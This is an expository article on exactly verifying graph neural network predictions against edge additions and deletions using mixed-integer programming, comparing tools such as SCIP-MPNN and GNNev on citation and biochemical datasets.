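# Certifying graph neural networks against structural attacks with mixed-integer programming

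## Graph neural networks, structural attacks and mixed-integer programs

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, made up of nodes, the edges that link them, and a list of numbers for each node. Companies and researchers use such models to flag fraudulent accounts, sort the papers in a citation network by topic, and predict properties of molecules. Someone who adds or removes a few edges can sometimes change the class that the model assigns, without altering the model itself. Certifying a trained model against such structural attacks on a given input means proving that no permitted set of edge changes alters the prediction. Mixed-integer programming, a form of mathematical optimisation that handles both yes-or-no decisions and continuous quantities, is one way to construct that proof or find a set of changes that alters the prediction.

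### Graphs, features and predictions

An input graph with $N$ nodes is described by two matrices. Each row of the feature matrix $X$ holds the numerical features of one node. The $N \times N$ adjacency matrix $A$ has $A_{u,v}=1$ if an edge runs from node $u$ to node $v$ and $A_{u,v}=0$ otherwise, so it is symmetric if the graph is undirected. In a citation network, nodes are papers, edges are citations, and a paper's features record which words of a fixed vocabulary occur in it. In a molecule, nodes are atoms and edges are chemical bonds.

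A graph neural network can classify nodes or whole graphs. Node classification usually involves one large graph. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) describes the usual setting, in which the classes of a few nodes are known and the network predicts the rest. Graph classification involves many small graphs, and the network assigns a single class to each.

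### One message-passing layer

A message-passing network works in layers. Each node $v$ starts with its own features as a vector $x_v^{(0)}$, and layer $l$ replaces the vector $x_v^{(l-1)}$ with a new one that depends on the node and its neighbours. With sum aggregation, Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, write the layer as

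$$x_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_v^{(l)} + \sum_{u \in V} w_{u\to v}^{(l)}\, x_u^{(l-1)}\, A_{u,v}\Big).$$

Here $V$ is the set of all nodes, $w_{u\to v}^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights and $b_v^{(l)}$ is a vector of constants, both learned in training. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The sum runs over every node, but the factor $A_{u,v}$ removes each term whose edge is absent. Node $v$ counts as its own neighbour, so the sum also includes its vector from the previous layer.

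Hojny and colleagues verify GraphSAGE, a common design that uses one weight matrix for a node's own vector and a second for the vectors of all its neighbours. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) also verify GraphSAGE in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, along with networks that take the mean or the maximum over the neighbours instead of the sum.

Removing one edge can change a node's output even if the node's own value stays the same. Suppose every node has a single number as its value, all weights equal 1, and the constant is −4. Node 0 has the value 1 and two neighbours with the values 2 and 3. The layer computes 1 + 2 + 3 − 4 = 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Without the edge to the neighbour with value 3, the total is 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, so ReLU outputs 0 and the next layer receives 0 from node 0 instead of 2.

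Each layer carries information one step further along the edges, so after $L$ layers a node's vector depends on nodes up to $L$ steps away. An attacker can therefore change the prediction for a node without modifying any of the node's own edges. The last message-passing layer has no ReLU. In node classification, it produces one score per class for every node, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. In graph classification, the network adds the final vectors of all nodes and passes the sum through one linear layer to get the graph's class scores.

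### Structural attacks at prediction time

A structural perturbation is a set of edges that an attacker adds to the input graph or removes from it. In the formula above, some entries of $A$ flip while the trained parameters $w$ and $b$ keep their values. Attackers may also alter node features or insert new nodes, but edge changes pose the harder mathematical problem because they alter which vectors enter which sums. Liu and colleagues give an example in which adding one edge to a graph of Amazon users made their network reclassify a fraudulent account as honest. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) point out in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* that worst-case analysis also makes sense without an adversary, when some edges are uncertain.

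In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data, so the trained network has different weights. A certificate for a network with fixed weights does not cover this. Poisoning is easy to confuse with an attack at prediction time in node classification, where the same large graph is often used for both training and prediction. In that case, the certificate assumes that the network was trained on the clean graph and that the edges changed afterwards.

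The word "local" has three meanings in this literature, and one experiment can involve more than one of them.

- A *local attack*, also called a targeted attack, aims at the prediction for a single node. A global attack tries to spoil the predictions for a group of nodes.
- A *local budget*, $q_v$, is the largest number of edge changes that the attacker may make at node $v$, whatever the attacker's aim. Its counterpart is the global budget $Q$, which caps the number of changes in the whole graph.
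- The *local attack strength*, $s$, is a single number from which experimenters compute all the local budgets at once. The formula gives larger budgets to nodes of higher degree, that is, with more neighbours. Bojchevski and Günnemann, who used it in 2019, justify this by the observation that such nodes tend to be more robust.

When Hojny and colleagues verify one paper in a citation network, they consider a local attack with a global budget of 10 and a local budget of 5 at every node, and they don't use $s$. A molecule has no target node, so the term "local attack" doesn't apply, but local budgets still do, and they compute these from $s = 2$, 3 or 4.

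### What a failed attack leaves open

An attack and a certificate are opposite claims about the same set of graphs. In their conference slides, Hojny and colleagues write an attack as a "there exists" statement (some permitted input changes the prediction) and a certificate as a "for all" statement (every permitted input leaves it unchanged). One example is enough to prove that an attack exists, but failing to find one, however many times, does not prove that none exists.

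The attempts may fail for reasons that have little to do with the network. Hojny and colleagues note that most published attacks follow gradients. These attacks treat the entries of $A$ as if they could vary smoothly, estimate which entries would hurt the prediction most, and flip those. Such a search can miss two edges that are harmless to flip one at a time but change the prediction together. Checking every combination is also impractical. A graph of 33 nodes has 528 pairs of nodes, and there are about 336 billion ways to choose five pairs to flip, before any limit per node. Bojchevski and Günnemann describe the result of testing defences only against known attacks as a cat-and-mouse game, in which some new attack always breaks the latest defence.

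An exact verifier finds the worst case over all permitted graphs instead of searching for a good attack. It does this by minimizing the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. If the minimum is positive for every rival, the prediction is robust. If some permitted graph makes the margin negative, the prediction is non-robust, and the verifier returns the edge changes, which anyone can check by running the network on the altered graph. If the computation reaches its time limit before establishing either result, the verifier reports a time-out.

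Time-outs are hard to avoid because exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard in general, as Liu and colleagues note, and no known method avoids very long running times on the worst inputs. Many verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on the minimum margin, which is easier. A positive bound proves that the prediction is robust, but a negative one is usually inconclusive, since the true minimum may still be above zero. An exact verifier can resolve those cases too, but it needs more computing time.

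### Mixed-integer programs and how solvers treat them

A linear program minimizes a linear expression subject to linear constraints, and software solves even large ones quickly. A mixed-integer program (MIP) also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. Such variables arise naturally in verification because an edge is either present (1) or absent (0). Each ReLU that can be either on or off also adds a 0/1 variable.

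An example with two variables contains all the ideas that solvers use. Suppose that an attacker may remove two edges. Let $a=1$ mean that the first edge goes and $b=1$ that the second one goes. Removing the first costs 2 units of budget, removing the second costs 3, and the attacker has 4 units. Suppose further that the network is so simple that the margin is a linear expression in $a$ and $b$. The problem is then

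$$\text{minimise } 6 - 4a - 5b \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2a + 3b \le 4,\quad a, b \in \{0,1\}.$$

The attacker can do nothing (margin 6), remove the first edge (margin 2) or remove the second (margin 1). Removing both would take 5 units, which exceeds the budget. The smallest margin is 1, which is positive, so the prediction is robust. Listing every option is infeasible with hundreds of edges, so a solver uses a different method.

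It begins with the LP relaxation, the same problem except that $a$ and $b$ can take any value between 0 and 1. The relaxed margin is smallest at $a=1$, $b=2/3$, where it equals 6 − 4 − 10/3 = −4/3. Two thirds of an edge can't be removed, so this is not a possible attack. But the relaxed problem also allows every choice in which $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, so the true minimum cannot be below −4/3. Such a lower bound is called a dual bound. Since this one is negative, it does not yet rule out an attack.

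The solver now branches. It picks a variable with a fractional value, here $b$, and splits the problem into two cases, $b=0$ and $b=1$, each with its own relaxation.

| Case | Relaxed minimum | Where it occurs | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| no variable fixed | −4/3 | $a=1$, $b=2/3$ | undecided, split on $b$ |
| $b=0$ | 2 | $a=1$ | whole-number solution, case closed |
| $b=1$ | −1 | $a=1/2$ | undecided, split on $a$ |
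| $b=1$, $a=0$ | 1 | $a=0$ | whole-number solution, case closed |
| $b=1$, $a=1$ | none | cost 5 exceeds 4 | impossible, case closed |

The dual bound for the whole problem is the lowest relaxed minimum among the current cases, which together cover all possibilities. It starts at −4/3, rises to −1 after the split on $b$, and reaches 1 after the split on $a$. Since the bound is then positive, the proof of robustness is complete. This procedure is called branch and bound. It saves work when cases close early, because the solver skips the remaining choices inside them.

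Verification needs only the sign of the minimum, so Hojny and colleagues stop their solver as soon as the dual bound is positive (robust) or it finds a whole-number solution with a negative margin (non-robust). If the 6 in the example were 7.5, the first relaxation would give a dual bound of 1/6, and the verdict would be robust without any branching. If it were 4.5, the choice $a=0$, $b=1$ would have a margin of −0.5, and the solver could stop on finding it, whatever the dual bound.

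This example uses unequal costs only to produce fractions. In the graph problem, every edge change counts as one unit, and fractions arise mainly from the constraints that describe the network. These constraints include bounds on the values that each node's vector can take. When the bounds are loose, the relaxation allows choices that no real graph allows, so the dual bound starts far below zero and the search tree grows. Much of the technical work in this field therefore goes into computing tight bounds with little computation. The solvers are general-purpose programs, and the two relevant here are SCIP, which is open source, and Gurobi, which is commercial.

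### The four datasets

Hojny et al. and Liu et al. both report results on four public datasets. For MUTAG and ENZYMES, the node and edge counts are averages per graph.

| Dataset | Classes | Features per node | Graphs | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 1,433 | 1 | 2,708 | 5,429 |
| CiteSeer | 6 | 3,703 | 1 | 3,312 | 4,715 |
| MUTAG | 2 | 7 | 188 | 17.9 | 39.6 |
| ENZYMES | 6 | 3 | 600 | 32.6 | 124.3 |

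Cora and CiteSeer are citation networks, and the node classification task is to predict each paper's research topic. Each graph supplies thousands of verification problems because any node can be the target. The graphs are sparse, with fewer than about two citations per paper on average, so each problem involves only a small neighbourhood. For a two-layer GNN, Hojny and colleagues keep only the nodes within two steps of the target, which is safe as long as the attacker can only remove edges.

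MUTAG and ENZYMES are biochemical datasets for graph classification. Each MUTAG graph is a molecule whose node features give the type of each atom, and the network predicts whether the compound causes mutations in a bacterium. Each ENZYMES graph is a protein whose nodes are stretches of the folded chain, such as helices and sheets, and the network predicts which of six broad enzyme classes the protein belongs to. The edge counts for both datasets include each undirected link twice, once per direction, so a typical MUTAG molecule has about 20 bonds. These graphs are much smaller than Cora, but every node contributes to the prediction, so none can be left out of the program.

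A prediction certified as stable can still be wrong, and the networks make many errors on these tasks. With sum aggregation, the networks that Liu and colleagues trained correctly classified 81% of test papers on Cora and 72% on CiteSeer, and 89% of test graphs on MUTAG and 68% on ENZYMES.

### A short chronology

The first certificates for graph neural networks came in 2019, when Zügner and Günnemann published a method for graph convolutional networks, an older design that weights neighbours by their degrees. It covered changes to node features only. In the same year, Bojchevski and Günnemann gave the first certificates against edge changes, for models that spread predictions through a graph using PageRank. Zügner and Günnemann (2020) then certified graph convolutional networks against edge changes in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations*.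 The mixed-integer encoding came separately from computer-aided molecular design, where researchers in 2023 and 2024 wrote trained graph neural networks as MIPs to search for molecules with high predicted scores. The edges are unknowns in such a search. Hojny and colleagues applied that encoding to verification in 2024 with their tool SCIP-MPNN. Liu and colleagues followed in August 2025 with GNNev, which they have since revised and which also handles mean and maximum aggregation. Two later verifiers do not use mixed-integer programming. In October 2025, Lu, Tan and Benedikt introduced RobLight in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*. It relies on lighter solvers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it outperforms GNNev, though it handles structural perturbations only. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks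 with Node and Edge Features* (2026) presents GNNV, which covers changes to the features of nodes and edges, and leaves structural perturbations to future work.

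## Choosing the label, the rival classes and the margin to certify

For a target node $t$, let $f_{t,c}(X,A)$ be the score that the network computes for class $c$, and let $c^*$ be the class with the highest score on the original graph $(X^*,A^*)$. Write $g_c$ for the margin over a rival class $c$, that is, $f_{t,c^*}-f_{t,c}$. Hojny and colleagues define the worst-case margin as its smallest value over all the graphs that the attacker can produce:

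$$m^t(c^*,c)=\min\big\{\,g_c(X,A)\;:\;A\in\mathcal P(A^*),\; X\in\mathcal P(X^*)\,\big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal P(A^*)$ is the set of adjacency matrices that the attacker can reach, and $\mathcal P(X^*)$ is the set of feature matrices the attacker can reach. In a purely structural attack, $\mathcal P(X^*)$ contains only $X^*$. The class $c^*$ is the one predicted for the original graph, and it stays fixed during the minimisation. Graph classification has no target node, so the scores are for the whole graph. The worst-case margin $m(c^*,c)$ is then the smallest value of $f_{c^*}-f_c$ over the same set of graphs.

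If the minimum $m^t(c^*,c)$ is positive, class $c$ scores below $c^*$ on every permitted graph, so the prediction can't change to $c$. It could still change to another class, so with $C$ classes, robustness requires $m^t(c^*,c)>0$ for all $C-1$ classes $c\neq c^*$.

A minimum of exactly zero is a tie, which the two main tools treat slightly differently. GNNev counts a tie as non-robust. For SCIP-MPNN, Hojny and colleagues require a positive lower bound in their description of the stopping rule but a non-negative one in their description of the verdicts. Exact ties should be rare in a network with real-valued weights, so their treatment matters much less than the choice of rival classes.

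### One rival or all of them

In their experiments, Hojny and colleagues compare the predicted class $c^*$ with only one rival, $c=(c^*+1) \bmod C$. If the classes are numbered 0 to $C-1$, this is the next class, or class 0 when the predicted class is the last. The test is complete on MUTAG, which has only two classes, but it covers just one of six rivals on Cora and one of five on CiteSeer and ENZYMES.

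In an invented example of what can go wrong, the network chooses among three classes and predicts class 0 for the target node. Only two edges are within reach of that node, and the attacker may delete one edge.

| Graph | Score of class 0 | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Margin over class 1 | Margin over class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| first edge deleted | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
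| second edge deleted | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The worst margin is +0.8 against class 1 and −0.2 against class 2. The shortcut tests only class 1, since (0 + 1) mod 3 = 1, and returns "robust". The full test returns "non-robust", because deleting the second edge changes the prediction to class 2. Testing only the runner-up on the original graph would give the same wrong answer as the shortcut, because the runner-up is also class 1. Each rival class has its own worst graph, and the scores on the original graph are a poor guide to which rival an attack can make the model predict.

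The shortcut can err only by calling a node robust when it isn't. A "non-robust" verdict is sound because if the rival outscores $c^*$ on some graph, $c^*$ no longer has the highest score and the prediction has changed, possibly to a third class. A "robust" verdict shows only that the prediction can't become the one class tested, so the number of robust nodes under the shortcut is an upper limit on the number that would pass the full test. The choice of rival is also arbitrary. Swapping the numbers of classes 1 and 2 in the example reverses the verdict, although the network and the graph are the same. Testing a single rival makes more sense when one particular confusion matters, such as a fraudulent account passing as honest, but then the user should pick the rival for that reason.

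GNNev can test all the rivals at once. Liu and colleagues write $y_{t,c}$ for the final score of class $c$ at node $t$ and ask the solver for a permitted graph that satisfies

$$\max_{c\neq c^*}\, y_{t,c}\;\ge\; y_{t,c^*}.$$

If the solver proves that no such graph exists, the prediction is robust against every rival. This is equivalent to solving $C-1$ separate minimisations and taking the lowest result, but it needs only one program. The maximum makes that program harder to solve, because the solver must choose a rival class as well as the edges to change.

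GNNev uses this all-rivals condition in its experiments across sum, max and mean aggregation, but not in its speed comparison with SCIP-MPNN. There, Liu and colleagues check only the rival $(c^*+1) \bmod C$ so that both tools solve the same problem, and they note that this gives a weaker guarantee. The robust counts from that comparison, which covers Cora, CiteSeer, MUTAG and ENZYMES, therefore count robustness against that one rival only. The two conditions are equivalent for MUTAG and for the two fraud datasets, Amazon and Yelp, because these have only two classes.

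Liu and colleagues don't report the two conditions side by side, but two of their tables allow a rough estimate. With sum aggregation and a global budget of two deletions, 2,404 Cora nodes are robust in the single-rival comparison. With the same settings, 1,943 are robust in an ablation study in which they switch off one part of their algorithm. The paper doesn't state which condition the ablation used, but it was probably the all-rivals one, since GNNev's average time per node also rises, from 5.1 to 7.8 seconds. If so, about a fifth of the nodes that pass against one rival fail when tested against all six. The same calculation for CiteSeer gives about an eighth.

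The shortcut of checking only one rival class hardly seems worthwhile on Cora. SCIP-MPNN needs less than half a second per node on average there, so solving six such programs would still be quick unless the other rivals turn out to be much harder. The shortcut makes more sense on ENZYMES, where some programs already reach a two-hour limit with one rival.

### The predicted label and the true label

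In all these formulas, $c^*$ is the class the network predicts, which may be wrong. In their introduction, Hojny and colleagues describe the usual objective in the literature as a margin between the correct class and the others, but their own definition uses the predicted class, as does GNNev's. This choice is practical because the true label of a new input is unknown, so a certificate for that input can only concern the prediction.

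Robustness alone is therefore no evidence of quality. A network whose weights are all zero and whose constants favour class 0 assigns class 0 to every node. Its margins don't depend on the edges, so every prediction is robust under any budget, and a verifier would certify 100% of the nodes even though the network has learned nothing. A network that mostly ignores the edges will also tend to score well on structural robustness, and may be less accurate as a result.

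The usual remedy is certified accuracy, the share of test nodes whose prediction is both correct and provably robust. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) reports it alongside the certified ratio, the share of predictions that are provably robust, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 test nodes correctly, 70 predictions are provably robust, and 55 are both. The certified ratio is 70% and the certified accuracy is 55%. Someone who knew only that 80 were correct and 70 were robust could conclude only that the certified accuracy lies between 50% and 70%. Certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy when the attack budget is zero, and it cannot rise as the budget grows.

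For the constant network, certified accuracy is the share of nodes that belong to class 0. This makes the problem clear on Cora, which has seven topics, but less clear on unbalanced data. If 95 of 100 accounts are honest, a network that labels every account honest has a certified accuracy of 95% but never detects a fraudulent one. Reporting certified accuracy separately for each class would be more informative here.

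The published counts for Cora and CiteSeer are closer to certified ratios. Both tools verify every node in these graphs, including those the network misclassifies and those it was trained on. For Amazon and Yelp, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 correctly classified nodes each, so the robust share is a share of correct predictions. Multiplying it by the test accuracy would not give the certified accuracy of the whole dataset, because they also balanced the two classes as far as possible and excluded nodes with more than 200 other nodes within three steps.

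### Many nodes, one attacker

If a verifier finds 300 non-robust nodes in a citation network, an attacker targeting any one of those papers can change its prediction, but may not be able to change all 300 predictions together.

Checking nodes separately can understate how many predictions stay unchanged under a single attack. Suppose the attacker can delete only one edge in the whole graph, and that deleting edge $e_1$ is the only way to change the prediction for node $u$, while deleting edge $e_2$ is the only way to change the prediction for node $v$. Checked separately, both nodes are non-robust, so the certified ratio is zero. But no single deletion changes both predictions. Even a larger budget may not let the attacker change both, because one prediction may change only if a certain edge is present and the other only if that edge is absent.

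Write $\hat c_n(A)$ for the predicted class of node $n$ and $T$ for the set of nodes of interest. Then

$$\sum_{n\in T}\;\min_{A}\;\mathbf 1\big[\hat c_n(A)=\hat c_n(A^*)\big]\;\;\le\;\;\min_{A}\;\sum_{n\in T}\mathbf 1\big[\hat c_n(A)=\hat c_n(A^*)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the prediction is unchanged and 0 otherwise, and $A$ ranges over the permitted graphs. On the left, the attacker may use a different graph for each node. On the right, one graph has to serve for all of them, as it does in reality. The per-node count is therefore a safe lower limit on how many predictions survive, but it can be far too low. This issue doesn't arise in the same way for ENZYMES and MUTAG, where every graph is a separate input with its own budget.

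A collective certificate is a lower bound on the right-hand side. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, compute one by combining existing per-node certificates, and it doesn't matter which method produced them. For edge deletions, the procedure needs two facts about each node $n$. One is $p_n$, the smallest number of deletions for which the per-node certificate fails. The other is $R_n$, the set of edges that can influence the prediction at all, which for a network with $L$ layers lie within $L$ steps of the node. Deletions outside $R_n$ can't hurt node $n$, so only those inside it count towards $p_n$. The attacker's best plan is then the solution of a small mixed-integer program:

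$$\min_{d,\,z}\;\sum_{n\in T}(1-z_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{e\in R_n} d_e\ge p_n z_n\;\;\text{for all } n\in T,\qquad \sum_e d_e\le Q,\qquad d_e,z_n\in\{0,1\}.$$

The variable $d_e$ is 1 if the attacker deletes edge $e$, and $z_n$ is 1 if node $n$ counts as lost. A node can count as lost only if the attacker deletes at least $p_n$ of the edges that influence it, and the total number of deletions may not exceed the global budget $Q$. The program minimizes the number of surviving nodes, so at least this many predictions survive any single attack within the budget. In the example above, $p_u=p_v=1$. If $e_1$ influences only $u$ and $e_2$ only $v$, the program can set just one of the two $z$ variables to 1, and the minimum is one surviving node.

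The program counts deletions but doesn't check whether they are the harmful ones. If both edges lie within reach of both nodes, deleting $e_1$ makes the program count both as lost, although $v$ would survive, and the certificate drops to zero. So even if the per-node results come from an exact verifier, the collective result is only a lower bound. This bound is at least as good as the plain count, and it improves on it most when the nodes' neighbourhoods overlap little.

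Schuchardt and colleagues usually solve only the LP relaxation, whose minimum is still a valid lower bound. On Cora, using the relaxation reduced the certified ratio for edge deletions by at most 4.3%. The time to solve the full integer program grew from 0.24 seconds to 64 hours as the budget increased.

In their best-known result, the average certifiable radius on CiteSeer rose from 7.18 to 351.73 for deleted node features (words removed from papers), not edges. This average runs over all budgets and weights each by the share of nodes certified at that budget, so a small share that survives at very large budgets raises it a lot. It does not mean that a typical paper withstands 351 changes to its own words. The count of individually certified nodes falls to zero once the budget exceeds every node's own certificate, but the collective count stays above zero until the budget is large enough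 for all the nodes together. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) has a similar result for feature changes on CiteSeer, where no node is certified individually above a budget of 150 but some are still certified collectively at 1,000.

For edges, the clearest evidence comes from an experiment on Cora-ML, a related citation graph, that allowed both feature and edge deletions. Among the combinations of deletions at which half the nodes were still certified, the plain count reached at most 6 feature deletions and the collective certificate reached 39. At a global budget of 1,000 edge deletions, adding a local budget of one deletion per node more than doubled the certified ratio.

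This approach fails when the attacker can add any edge, because the attacker can then bring any node within two steps of any other. Every edge may then influence every node, and the collective certificate is no better than the plain count. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) tackles a related case, in which the attacker adds new nodes and connects them to the graph. The exact problem is NP-hard, and the paper relaxes it to a linear program.

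A collective program can also encode the model itself instead of relying on per-node certificates. Sabanayagam and colleagues do this for label poisoning, where the attacker changes training labels. Their mixed-integer program has one 0/1 variable per test node and maximises the number of predictions that a single set of label changes can flip, so the answer is exact for very wide networks. For every graph neural network compared on a two-class version of Cora-ML, with a fifth of the labels under attack, the per-node method certified nothing and the collective one certified over 40% of predictions. With a tenth of the labels under attack, a different architecture came first under each method. An equally exact program for edge changes would have to encode the network around all target nodes at once, which on Cora means most of the graph instead of one small neighbourhood. SCIP-MPNN and GNNev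 both verify each node separately.

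## Setting local budgets, global budgets and attack strength

A "robust" verdict covers only the graphs in the permitted set $\mathcal P(A^*)$, so its value depends on which graphs that set contains. If the budgets are very large, the attacker can turn the input into any graph on the same nodes. Hojny and colleagues call the verification problem meaningless in that case, because the basic assumption is that the altered graph resembles the original. If the budgets are very small, the set may contain only the original graph, and then every network is robust, even an untrained one. The published budgets don't always show how close an experiment comes to either extreme.

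### Two sets of permitted graphs

For graph classification, Hojny and colleagues work with undirected graphs and let the attacker both add and remove edges. The permitted set $\mathcal P_1(A^*)$ contains every symmetric matrix $A$ of zeros and ones that satisfies

$$\sum_{u,v\in V}\big|A_{u,v}-A^*_{u,v}\big|\le 2Q\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{u\in V}\big|A_{u,v}-A^*_{u,v}\big|\le q_v\;\text{ for every node } v.$$

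Each term is 1 if the attack flips that entry and 0 if it doesn't. The first sum therefore counts the flipped entries in the whole matrix, and the second counts those in column $v$, which lists the neighbours of $v$. The global budget $Q$ is a number of edges, and an undirected edge between $u$ and $v$ occupies two entries, $A_{u,v}$ and $A_{v,u}$, so the global condition has a factor of 2. Column $v$ contains only one of the two entries, so the local condition needs no such factor. Changing one edge therefore uses one unit each of $Q$, $q_u$ and $q_v$, and the attacker can't change it if either end has a local budget of zero.

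For node classification the graphs are directed and the attacker can only delete. The set $\mathcal P_2(A^*)$ contains every matrix of zeros and ones, symmetric or not, that satisfies

$$A_{u,v}\le A^*_{u,v}\;\text{ for all } u,v,\qquad \sum_{u,v\in V}\big(A^*_{u,v}-A_{u,v}\big)\le Q,\qquad \sum_{u\in V}\big(A^*_{u,v}-A_{u,v}\big)\le q_v\;\text{ for every node } v.$$

The first condition allows an entry to change from 1 to 0 but not from 0 to 1. A directed edge occupies a single entry, so the factor 2 disappears. Column $v$ lists the edges that point into $v$, so deleting the edge from $u$ to $v$ counts against the local budget of $v$, not $u$. A node with thirty outgoing edges can lose all of them even if its own local budget is zero, as long as $Q$ is at least 30 and each node they point to has a local budget of at least 1.

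Neither definition covers the diagonal entries $A_{v,v}$, which carry a node's own vector into the sum. In a toy example on their slides, Hojny and colleagues let the attacker remove a node from its own list of neighbours. For a real network, the definitions are most naturally read as keeping the diagonal fixed, since dropping a node's own features does not change any edge. The question does not arise in GNNev because its graphs have no self-loops and a separate weight matrix multiplies the node's own vector.

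### Why additions are harder than deletions

A network with $L$ layers computes the score of a target node $t$ from the nodes that can reach $t$ in at most $L$ steps. Deleting edges can't create a path to $t$, so a node outside this $L$-step neighbourhood before the attack stays outside it. The verifier can therefore discard all such nodes without affecting the answer.

The target's two-step neighbourhood is enough for a two-layer GraphSAGE network with sum aggregation, but not for a two-layer graph convolutional network. Hojny and colleagues point out that deleting an edge just outside this neighbourhood can change the degree of a node inside it, which in a graph convolutional network changes the weights on the messages that reach the target.

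This argument fails if the attacker can also add edges. Suppose a two-layer network runs on a directed graph the size of Cora, and the target has two incoming edges, as does each of its two neighbours. A single new edge can affect the target if it points to the target or to one of these neighbours. There are 2,705 possible new edges into each of the three nodes, or 8,115 in total. With two additions, the attacker can also link a distant paper $x$ to the target and another paper $w$ to $x$. There are more than seven million such pairs of edges, which together involve every node in the graph. Hojny and colleagues conclude that the set of graphs is too large to optimise over, and allow only deletions for node classification, as Zügner and Günnemann did in 2020.

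This problem is less severe in graph classification, because every node is in the program from the start and additions only bring in new pairs of nodes. An average MUTAG molecule has 18 atoms and about 20 bonds, so allowing additions raises the number of pairs the attacker can change from about 20 to all 153.

The two groups disagree about whether SCIP-MPNN handles edge additions. Liu and colleagues write in a footnote that it does not implement them, and they compare the tools on deletions alone. Hojny and colleagues state that their graph classification experiments include attacks that both add and remove edges, and their conference slides list the same two operations. The published MUTAG and ENZYMES verdicts would be much weaker if they covered only deletions. Users can test their version of the software on a small graph where adding one edge changes the prediction but no deletion does.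 If the tool returns "robust" under budgets that permit that addition, it isn't considering additions.

### The fragile edge set

GNNev replaces the choice between "deletions only" and "everything" with a list. The fragile edge set $F$ contains the pairs of nodes whose edge the attacker may change. If a pair in $F$ has an edge, the attacker may delete it, and if it has none, the attacker may add one. Liu and colleagues took the idea from Bojchevski and Günnemann's 2019 definition and dropped a separate list of fixed edges, which was redundant. With $E$ for the original edges and $\tilde E$ for the edges after the attack, the structural conditions are

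$$E\setminus F\;\subseteq\;\tilde E\;\subseteq\;E\cup F,\qquad |E\,\triangle\,\tilde E|\le Q,\qquad |\mathcal N(v)\,\triangle\,\tilde{\mathcal N}(v)|\le q_v\;\text{ for every node } v.$$

$\mathcal N(v)$ and $\tilde{\mathcal N}(v)$ are the sets of nodes with an edge into $v$ before and after the attack. The symbol $\triangle$ denotes the elements that belong to exactly one of two sets, so $|E\,\triangle\,\tilde E|$ is the number of deleted edges plus the number of added ones. The left-hand condition allows the attacker to add or delete only edges in $F$. If $F=E$, the attacker can delete any existing edge but cannot add new ones, which gives exactly $\mathcal P_2$.

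The set $\mathcal P_1$ is not quite a special case of GNNev's set, because GNNev's definition uses directed edges and has no symmetry condition. If a chemical bond is stored as two directed edges, the attacker can, under the definition as written, delete one direction and keep the other, and removing the whole bond uses two units of the global budget. To cover $\mathcal P_1$, one can put all pairs into $F$ and set GNNev's global budget to $2Q$, with the same local budgets. The resulting set contains every graph in $\mathcal P_1$ and many others in which some edges exist in only one direction. A "robust" verdict would then carry over to $\mathcal P_1$, but a "non-robust" verdict might depend on one of these asymmetric graphs. Because GNNev counts each direction separately, a global budget of 2 may not allow the same attacks in both tools.

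GNNev's encoding has one yes-or-no variable for every pair in $F$. Liu and colleagues report that computing time grows rapidly with the size of $F$, which they name as a practical limitation. For their experiments with additions, they therefore sampled several missing edges per node and put only those into $F$. They call GNNev a conditional exact verifier because its answer is exact only for the $F$ that the user supplies. On a graph the size of Cora, five sampled additions per node would cover less than 0.2% of the possible new edges into that node. Sampling therefore works much better for finding weaknesses than for guaranteeing robustness. A "non-robust" verdict is still sound, because the verifier has found a real attack, but a "robust" verdict doesn't rule out attacks that use the other 99.8%.

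A better use of $F$ is to describe what the attacker controls. If a fraudster owns three accounts, $F$ can contain just the pairs that involve those accounts. That set is small and leaves out only edges that the attacker cannot change.

### Local budgets from a single number

A graph of 30 nodes needs 30 local budgets. Hojny and colleagues compute them for graph classification from the local attack strength $s$:

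$$q_v=\max\{0,\; d_v-d_{\max}+s\}.$$

Here $d_v$ is the degree of node $v$ and $d_{\max}$ is the largest degree in the graph. A node with the largest degree gets a budget of $s$, a node with one neighbour fewer gets $s-1$, and so on. Nodes of degree $d_{\max}-s$ or less get a budget of zero.

For example, a graph with seven nodes, $a$ to $g$, and the eight edges $ab$, $ac$, $ad$, $ae$, $bc$, $bf$, $cg$ and $de$ has degrees 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. It has 21 pairs of nodes, so without local budgets a global budget of $Q=2$ would permit 232 graphs: the original, 21 with one change and 210 with two. The local budgets reduce this number as follows.

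| $s$ | Budgets of $a,b,c,d,e,f,g$ | Pairs that can change | Most changes at once | Graphs permitted if $Q=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 4 | 44 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 21 | 8 | 202 |

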